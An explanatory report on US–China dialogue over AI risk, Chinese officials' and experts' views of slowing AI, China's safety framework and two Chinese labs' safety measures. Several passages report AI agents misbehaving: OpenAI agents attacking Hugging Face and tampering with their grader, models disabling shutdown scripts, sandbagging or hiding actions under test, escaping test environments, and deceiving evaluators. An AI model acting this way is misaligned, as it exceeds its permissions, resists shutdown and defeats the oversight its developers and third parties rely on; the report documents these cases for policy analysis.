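# US–China talks on AI risk and Chinese views of an AI slowdown

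## The two AI powers, who speaks for China, and what a slowdown means

The United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models. People in both countries who build, study and regulate these models share many worries, including that developers could lose control of their AI systems, but they disagree about how fast AI should advance. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for slower progress, and the Chinese officials and experts who have responded mostly refuse to slow down while China is behind. Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could keep it from catching up, The Straits Times reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The two governments have still agreed to talk and to set up an incident alert channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents.

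### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, was one in 2023 but has long since been surpassed. In September 2026, The Straits Times cited Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, and Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, as examples of frontier models, and described China as slightly behind at the cutting edge.

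Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train models and run them for customers. China has much less of it than the United States. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that American compute might exceed China's by a factor of ten to a hundred, and that serving existing customers used up most of what his side had. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) carries his remarks in English. The shortage is partly due to American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Sky News Arabia reported in *الصين تدعو لتعزيز التعاون الدولي في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي* that Washington announced tighter chip rules in November 2026, the same week that China hosted a summit of Pacific Rim leaders.

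Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer might ask a leading American model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this maliciously. China called the accusation groundless. Distillation is one form of fast following, which covers all the ways a trailing developer gains from the leader's work.

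An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, is one whose "weights" (its trained numerical parameters) anyone can download, run and modify. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that a developer has little power to withdraw or control such a model once people have downloaded copies, so a rule that takes effect only after release may come too late.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. A model might write the training code, run the experiments and choose which changes go into the next version. If that version is better at the same work, the cycle can speed up, and human checks may not keep pace.

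Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A much-cited warning sign came in July 2026, when a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack and tried to interfere with the system grading their performance, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In that case, people temporarily lost control of particular agents. The larger fear is that nobody will be able to shut agents down at all, for instance because they have spread across a network of hijacked computers.

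The Trump administration likes to call AI in general "superintelligence", or SI, while most other writers use the word only for AI far beyond human ability.

### What people mean by a slowdown

In the broad sense, a slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast AI capabilities grow. People use the word for at least six different measures, and someone who rejects one may not reject the others.

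A pause stops growth for a time. The best-known proposal is a 2023 open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, did not sign it, according to The Indian Express article *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. A company can also pause on its own, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, suggests that a government could impose a pause by making companies spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers, which would leave none for training new ones.

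In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls for limiting the rate of AI progress. He calls this "pacing", which means slowing capability growth, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. A rate is hard to regulate directly, so the AI Futures Project offers a workable substitute, which is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Each generation of models would then have to wait before helping to build the next. The rule is also politically attractive because it would restrict companies little if recursive self-improvement turns out to be slow, which gives sceptics less reason to oppose it.

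A ceiling on capability is a fixed limit that no model may exceed, however slowly its developer approaches it. Enforcing it requires testing models, and companies would have a motive to make theirs score badly. A variant limits risk instead. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. The AI Futures Project gives the example of less than 1% existential risk per month, where existential risk means the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power. Under that rule, a developer could go ahead with a very capable model if it made a good enough case that the model was safe. The weakness is that the rule depends entirely on the assessors' judgement. Companies would lobby the assessors, and a hostile government could abuse their power to decide.

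A cut in compute limits the inputs to AI research rather than capability itself. In one version from the same group, companies must devote 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* instead recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for research and development, a rising tax below the cap, and a separate limit on any single training run to catch evasion. Inspectors can count chips and hours more easily than they can judge risk. But with a fixed percentage, most of the extra time comes early, while models are still fairly weak, and the AI Futures Project thinks that time would be more useful later.

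A delay before release holds a finished model back from the public. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* describes an agreement under which each laboratory waits at least two weeks between major releases, then four, then six, up to a negotiated maximum of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI models, has said that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from release. A delay would give society time to prepare. But the company could keep advancing its capabilities and using the unreleased model to help build its successor, so a delay barely counts as a slowdown in the sense above.

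Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, wants restrictions on AI systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such restrictions would leave the rest of the field alone. He proposed them at a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 and said in the same remarks that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Readers who see only a headline about a Chinese refusal can easily miss a proposal like this.

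### Who speaks for China

Alice Miller, a former China analyst at the CIA, judges the authority of a Chinese statement by where its issuer stands in the institutional hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) turns her rule into a guide for readers of the Chinese press. Leaders' speeches and ministry statements rank high, above articles signed by individual scholars.

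Xi Jinping, China's president and head of the Communist Party, outranks every other Chinese leader. Lingua Sinica counted his name in close to 600 headlines in the Party's flagship newspaper, the *People's Daily*, in 2025, more than three times as many as for the premier, Li Qiang. Outsiders used to learn his views on AI mainly from official summaries of study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. The analyst Paul Triolo explained in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* that experts brief the leaders at these sessions and Xi signals his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. In July 2026, Xi gave a public speech on AI in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. He called for keeping AI "always under human control" and for measures to "forestall loss of control". He also wanted AI to advance "with both speed and stability", and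 he opposed stretching the idea of national security too far, which sounds like a complaint about American restrictions.

Even statements at this level need interpreting. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She also warned that "controllable", a long-standing term in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She is not sure that China's leaders fear the same failures as Western safety researchers. Translation adds ambiguity because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safe" and "secure". When the senior security official Chen Yixin wrote about AI dangers in September 2026, he meant hostile forces using AI against China's political system and critical infrastructure.

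The foreign ministry speaks for the government, but often only on the exact question a reporter has asked. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in response to a question about Amodei's essay that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, as The Korea Times reported in *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). In Zhao's reading, Guo objected to the way Amodei framed China and took no position on any particular way of slowing down. That reading is more careful than the view of many readers that Guo was rejecting a slowdown, and it fits his wording better.

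Regulators and standards bodies write the most detailed texts, but foreign readers have to check which ones are binding. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, is guidance that lists self-improving models and models that deceive their evaluators among the risks. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services are binding on companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China.

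State advisers are the Chinese voices foreigners hear most often on AI risk. They include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who advises China's cabinet. All three are prominent in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' government AI safety institutes. The association represents China abroad and advises the government, and its leaders credibly claim official support, but its exact tie to the state is unclear, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Advisers have access to decision-makers but don't make the decisions themselves. In 2025, Singer described the AI safety camp as still a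 minority in Chinese technology policy circles, but gaining influence. A Free Press Journal headline blurred the distinction between advisers and decision-makers by referring to "Chinese leaders" when the speakers were Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee, and other experts at a university forum.

Company researchers have no authority over policy, but they know the technology and can be strikingly frank. At the January conference Lin put the chance of any Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said the gap with the United States might be widening the same week his company's shares began trading, according to Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US*. Foreigners may hear less of this frankness in future, because travel restrictions make such conversations abroad harder to arrange.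 By May 2026 the government had begun requiring top AI staff at private firms to get approval before travelling abroad, The Straits Times reported in *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September The Business Times reported in *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) that the rule now covered some spouses and children. The stated purpose of the rule is to prevent technology leaks.

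State media cause the most confusion. A *People's Daily* editorial represents the Party's Central Committee. The *Global Times*, a tabloid from the same publisher, has to earn its own money, and Miller holds that nothing in it is authoritative in any meaningful sense. That may go slightly too far. The propaganda system has used the paper to send deliberately vague signals, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"*, and the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss reads such outlets as a guide to the limits of acceptable debate and to the nationalist pressure that the government chooses to tolerate. Still, the paper does not speak for Xi. When it called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", the newsletter writer Alberto wrongly attributed the phrase to Xi in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

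The scarcity of Chinese voices in favour of a slowdown is weak evidence about what Chinese experts privately think, because people in China can be punished for dissent. Zhu Hengpeng, an economist at a leading state think tank, reportedly disappeared into custody after making disparaging remarks about the economy in a private chat group, as Freedom House recounts in *Beijing's economic censorship*. Human Rights Watch, in *Research is not a crime* (2026), describes self-censorship as common even among foreign scholars of China. Zhu's remarks were not about AI, and Xi's own remarks have made AI risk a fairly safe subject, but saying in public that China should stop trying to catch up would be riskier.

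The warnings Chinese scientists do give about AI deserve more trust than some foreigners allow. In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, the blogger logogram found that most of these statements were in Chinese, and that many came from speeches given to wholly Chinese audiences and never promoted abroad. This suggests they were not a show for foreigners.

### Who speaks for the United States

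Americans openly disagree about AI. President Donald Trump described efforts to slow it as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead. At the November summit in Shenzhen, he said that AI called for great care but opposed regulating it, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV's *Lãnh đạo Mỹ* (2026). His views have the most influence in the executive branch, which runs both the export controls and the talks with Beijing.

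The Treasury matters because its secretary, Scott Bessent, has handled the AI talks with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Bessent wants AI laboratories held accountable for what they make and wants the United States to stay ahead of China. Congress would have to pass any lasting law. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that a moratorium would give China the competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves, but other members may vote differently.

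The main American advocates of a slowdown are the AI companies. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's September essay, and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington in an open letter to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. Company heads can bind only their own firms. Amodei and Altman have each promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with employee-like access, but Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government help, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

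Chinese commentators can misread this as easily as Americans misread the *Global Times*. In the *Global Times* article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Chinese experts treat the companies' appeal and the officials' refusal as two parts of one plan to contain China. They are partly right, since Amodei and Bessent both want to keep the American lead. But the president was attacking the proposal that these experts attribute to a common American strategy.

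## What Chinese experts and officials fear, and what China does about it

Chinese premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum's annual "Summer Davos" meeting in Dalian in June 2026 that people could not ignore "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses". If governance failed to keep pace, he said, "there could be serious consequences", according to an AFP report in The Standard. Li was talking about technology in general, with AI as his example, and he also credited AI with making innovation more efficient. He wanted regulation to catch up but did not ask anyone to build more slowly.

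Other senior officials have said the same for years. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects their statements and gives a source for each. MIRI is an American group that wants an international halt to building superintelligence, so it had reason to pick encouraging quotations. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, said that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025 the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" would end in a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that everyone ignores. Ding's remark comes closest of these to a complaint about speed, because he blamed the race itself. He proposed a set of rules under the United Nations as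 the answer.

The foreign ministry's position in September 2026 also looks less dismissive when its spokesman's remarks from two consecutive days are read together. On 14 September the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, made his remark about "fearmongering". The next day, when reporters asked again about the American warnings, he called on countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He added that China puts equal emphasis on development and security.

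Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, explained in DigiChina why officials talk about safety more than they used to. While Chinese models lagged well behind, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate applications. As the models approached the frontier, safety became more prominent in leaders' speeches. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow. If she is right about the cause, official concern should keep growing as China catches up. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, was more cautious in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026, saying that the leadership had opened AI safety for discussion but had not settled on a view. His assessment predates Li's speech in Dalian and Xi's in Shanghai.

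### What the scientists say

Some of China's best-known scientists go much further than the officials. Andrew Yao warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. Zeng Yi, who works on AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. In a 2024 interview, he compared how a superintelligence would see people to how people see ants. On a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. MIRI quotes all these statements.

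Zeng also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so at least one prominent Chinese scientist has publicly supported a slowdown. But the pause would have required little of China at the time. Only OpenAI had a model as strong as GPT-4, so a pause would have held back American developers while Chinese developers caught up. Zeng's signature shows that he fears the technology, but it is weak evidence of whether he would want China to stop while it is behind.

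Zheng Nanning's views carry particular weight because he has briefed China's leadership. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that he spoke to the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and three months later warned a Shanghai audience that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control. (Concordia AI is a research group in Beijing and Singapore that tracks AI safety in China.) Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, who heads the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new standards group on AI safety and urged it in March 2026 to anticipate frontier risks. Company founders have started to discuss safety too. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu have both spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and both stressed safety evaluation, according to Tsinghua CISS,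 the university's international security centre.

These men are not typical. In late 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a large state think tank, published a long safety report that acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI. CAICT gave that risk medium-to-low priority because it thought such an event unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes experts and industry people in 2026 as still mainly concerned with American chip restrictions, model filing, content rules and copyright. Many of them also think that China already regulates AI fairly thoroughly, and they wonder why the United States, which has no basic federal framework, presents itself as the leader on safety.

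Chinese and Western experts may mean different things by the same words. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) reports that Chinese writers have no established definition of AI "loss of control" and usually treat it as anything short of control. One author may therefore mean a model that resists being switched off, while another means a chatbot whose output the censors cannot predict. Rebecca Arcesati pointed out in DigiChina that an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before Xi's Shanghai speech, used a broad definition that included preserving human judgement and power. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia, thinks the difference is smaller than it looks. He says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

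### Cyberattack, political order and jobs

When Chinese officials call AI dangerous, they are often thinking of hacking. In his September article, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Models could do that harm while working as intended, so a slowdown would ease his fear only if it slowed the Americans. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, asked for particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of their test environments and attack real systems. Such a model would be acting against its developer's wishes, which is much closer to what Western researchers mean by loss of control.

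Some Chinese analysts link the two fears. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, one group argued in May 2026 that losing control of AI could set off crises in nuclear, biological, financial and social systems at once, and that only China and the United States could lead an international response.

Political order is a separate concern that takes up much of the official literature. A Korean commentary in OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, lists items in China's main safety framework that have no counterpart in American proposals. They include content that threatens the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare", and "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits them. The commentary concludes that Americans fear technology escaping from people, while China fears technology escaping from state and social order. This overstates the contrast, because the same framework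 also describes models that refuse to shut down. Still, counting Chinese "AI safety" documents would overstate concern about runaway AI, because the count would include a lot of censorship policy. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research that found political requirements increasingly built into technical standards for generative AI.

Job losses may be the fear that people in China can voice least freely. The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* (2026) found that policymakers and the public were highly optimistic about AI, and noted that officials who promote it as a source of economic growth may also be silencing pessimists. Censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and state media have compared people who worry about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.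 The government has recently begun to address AI's effects on employment more directly. Still, a Chinese professor can probably warn about losing control of AI more freely than a taxi driver can complain about robotaxis, because Xi often raises the risk of losing control himself, while complaining about robotaxis means criticising a policy. Foreign readers probably hear too much about loss of control and too little about job losses.

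### What surveys can and cannot show

Very little survey evidence on AI risk has come out of China, so it is hard to tell whether ordinary researchers share the fears of the famous ones. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (*Survey*, 2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the country's two most prestigious universities. Eighty percent agreed or strongly agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7.5% disagreed.

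The sample is a good size for two universities, and many of China's future AI researchers will come from them. It does not represent today's researchers or the general public, and the students answered before AI agents were in wide use. The survey's wording is a bigger limitation than its sample. People tend to agree with statements they are shown, which probably raised the 80% somewhat. The statement is also about the overall balance of benefits and harms. Someone who expects AI to be very useful but sees a one-in-twenty chance of disaster could honestly agree with it, so the figure doesn't measure how many students fear loss of control.

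Self-censorship probably pushes the answers in the same direction. Saying that AI will do good is safe because the government agrees, and a cautious student has no reason to volunteer doubts. The effect is likely small here, but it would be far larger on a question such as whether China should stop trying to catch up. Little is lost in translating "more good than harm", but translation could make answers to a question about AI "safety" useless, because some respondents would read *anquan* as data security or as protection from forbidden content.

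Chinese researchers would not be unusual in worrying little about human extinction. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the British research programme Responsible AI UK, sorted thousands of written answers from AI researchers about what worried them. Only 3% said they worried most about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, and that fear was not among the ten most common. The 3% counts only each person's greatest worry, so it leaves out anyone who ranked extinction second. There is no separate figure for Chinese researchers.

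Nobody appears to have published a survey asking Chinese researchers or the Chinese public whether China should slow down while the United States leads. The evidence on that question comes from public statements by the people who have the most to lose from giving the wrong answer.

### The dangers in Framework 3.0

TC260 released its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. It wrote the framework with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, and had published earlier versions in 2024 and 2025, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Guo's remark about fearmongering came the same day, so the framework is a useful check on what Chinese specialists were worried about at the time.

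The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve on their own. It asks whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond what people can predict and control, and calls for vigilance. The same worry leads Amodei to propose pacing, but the framework's first chapter gives development and security equal weight and then makes promoting innovation "the first priority", with risk prevention as the starting point and the goal of governance. It recommends tolerance towards research, and regulatory "sandboxes" where companies may make mistakes under supervision. It reserves prompt action for risks to the public interest, national security or human survival.

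The catalogue of risks is concrete. Under the heading of behaviour that departs from expectations, TC260 lists models that acquire system privileges and outside resources without permission, get around protections, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box gives reported cases:

- Some models received an order to shut down and kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
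- Some models noticed that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a better verdict.
- Some models exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real systems outside.

The last case closely matches the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, though TC260 names no company. The committee concludes from these cases that if models can tell when someone is testing them, test results become less reliable. So do the limits that depend on those results, which matters for any agreement between governments.

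The same chapter also covers cyberattacks in which no person intends any harm. An AI agent given a legitimate task may, on its own, plan and carry out an attack on a system to help complete the task. TC260 notes that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks and broken through the limits of test environments. It warns that defences based on fixed rules could fail against AI-driven attacks.

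TC260 also counts export controls among AI's inherent safety risks, in the same chapter of its framework as the passages on deception that an American might welcome. Its grounds are that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and unilateral restrictions to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. Supply interruptions can cause real failures, and other governments worry about them too. But a Chinese negotiator could also use this item to argue that lifting American chip controls would be a safety measure.

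The three editions show how Chinese specialists have changed their minds. The 2024 edition said only that one could not rule out a future AI that obtained resources, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and a principle called "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website spoke of "AI breaking loose", according to Outlook India. The 2025 edition also covered open-source models and catastrophic risks at much greater length, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, and its technical measures already included kill switches, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The 2026 edition described things that models had already done as well as hypothetical risks.

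### What the framework asks of developers, and why it does not bind them

Under the framework, developers should check a model's safety during training, when problems are easier to fix than after release. An appendix describes how to manage agents, much as a company manages its staff. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person must approve high-risk operations. When an agent is retired, the operator withdraws its credentials and stops any processes still running. OhmyNews describes these rules, along with a five-level scale for grading risks. One ordinary way people lose control of agents is by forgetting that an agent still has access to something, and the rules would help with that.

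None of this is legally binding on companies. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the framework also gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to keep monitoring a model while it trains. TC260 leaves the tests largely to others. The Carnegie Endowment concluded from the 2025 edition that China was trying to make frontier AI safer without heavy-handed regulation, which would work only if the country built a very good system of evaluations. CAICT runs such evaluations, but *ChinAI #351* reports that it invited companies to register for its 2026 round, so a company with a dangerous model could choose not to take part.

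In China, though, guidance often comes before binding rules. The framework informs national standards, which inform the rules for each industry, which in turn inform how companies grade their risks. This process has already begun for agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that identified "operational loss of control" as a security risk. It calls on developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and leaves final decisions to users. Officials have started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse says would be the first in the world. Until it takes effect, much of the detailed guidance on agents is in voluntary practice guides, including one from July 2026 on deploying agents securely and a draft from September on developing them.

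### The binding rules and the missing AI law

China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, can require a security assessment and a filing with regulators before launch. After launch, the company has to police content, protect users and label AI-generated material. The rules also cover how a company handles training data and how its staff annotate it during development. Regulators can inspect both the data and the algorithms. In this respect, Chinese officials have formal powers that American federal officials lack.

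The weakness of those powers is that they depend on a company offering a public service. A company that trains a powerful model and uses it only inside its own laboratory, for instance to help build the next model, doesn't offer one. The Interim Measures therefore give regulators little power over recursive self-improvement, the danger that TC260 raised in its preface. Publishing open weights may not clearly count as a public service either, according to Zhao, and most of China's best-known models are open-weight. The rules also don't provide for embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposes.

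Where the rules do apply, they can be strict. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished the Interim Measures, and several launched major products as soon as the rules took effect. So Beijing has already made its own industry delay releases, when that industry was well behind the United States. Officials acted to keep control of the content chatbots gave the public, and they did not limit training.

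In April 2026, three government bodies issued rules for chatbots that play a companion or a fictional character. The rules took effect on 15 July and require any platform whose companion bots have more than 100,000 monthly users to submit a security assessment. Before that date, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all closed the feature that let users build such bots, according to *AI Under Heaven—01*. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that the final rules were softer on industry than the draft. Also in April, the industry ministry and nine other institutions required universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects in advance. Those committees could in theory examine a dangerous training run, but their members work for the organisation that wants to do the training.

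China still has no single AI law. When legislators revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, they added a passage on AI that signalled its importance but created no new duties for developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes this as part of a wider strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a new one. Legal experts have proposed their own drafts of an AI law, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered in October 2026. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects tighter regulation soon. In a July speech, Xi called for new laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems, and she thinks the most likely first results are more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what providers can release.

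Export controls may come first. In October 2026 the government published draft rules that would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and would restrict AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. The draft cites the risk to critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. It was still open for public comment when The Indian Express reported on it in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Arcesati had asked in July whether such controls would come from concern about runaway models or from fear of leaking know-how. Neither motive fits the draft especially well, because its stated target is misuse by hackers.

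### Promises and published safety plans

Chinese companies have signed several safety pledges. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to sign (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept its promise by October 2025, and that compliance was patchy elsewhere too. At home, Chinese firms made a set of commitments that the China AI Safety and Development Association repeated and slightly widened in July 2025. DeepSeek, the best known of them abroad, did not join that second round. Thirteen companies later signed separate commitments on agent safety.

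American companies have published fuller safety frameworks than Chinese ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names five developers that have published and updated such frameworks, all American or American-owned: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, says these frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. It also observes that companies published them as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so the difference between the two countries may reflect legal deadlines more than levels of concern.

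The clearest Chinese exception is the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it published a plan with Concordia for managing frontier risks, and it tested models against the plan. The plan sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological risks, deception, self-replication and AI research that runs without human control. The laboratory has state backing and is presumably under less pressure to release products than DeepSeek or Moonshot.

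Tests of the models themselves are less flattering. In late 2025, CAICT tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cites an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. In August 2026, researchers said that the later Kimi K3 had got around the limits of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about it. In May 2026, Concordia's monitoring of frontier models found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. A company can often reduce misuse by training its model to refuse certain requests, but nobody has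 an equally simple fix for a model that deceives its evaluators.

### Two companies that accepted a cost

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compared the model with the leading American systems. Zhipu held back the public release of the weights and limited the most sensitive hacking features to vetted security partners. It also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in 269 open-source projects. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia, knows of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds.

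The vetting lasts only until Z.ai publishes the weights. The company acknowledged that it would then have no control over how people modified them. The delay can also bring in revenue, since customers who want the model early have to buy access from Z.ai. Schaefer notes that rising training costs already make closed models more tempting for Chinese developers. That does not show that Z.ai acted for money, and the vulnerability ledger is useful to defenders during the delay.

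Moonshot's measure changes the model itself. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026, the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and reward. It kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the released model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. People who download the weights can fairly easily remove a trained habit of refusing, but they have to train the model again to give it knowledge it never acquired.

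The 9.5 points Moonshot gave up look smaller next to its progress since the previous model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) put that model's hacking score at 33%, and the new model still scored 48 points higher. The draft export controls came out a week before the announcement and may have influenced it. They are unlikely to explain the decision to filter, because a developer has to choose its training data well before a model is finished.

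Moonshot says it aims not to publish open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This rule is easy to follow while Moonshot trails, because an American closed model has usually moved the frontier already and Moonshot may publish anything up to that level. The rule would start to constrain Moonshot if it took the lead. The promise has some value because it covers that case, which worries Americans most. But it applies only to cyber capability and open weights, and Moonshot can revise it at any time.

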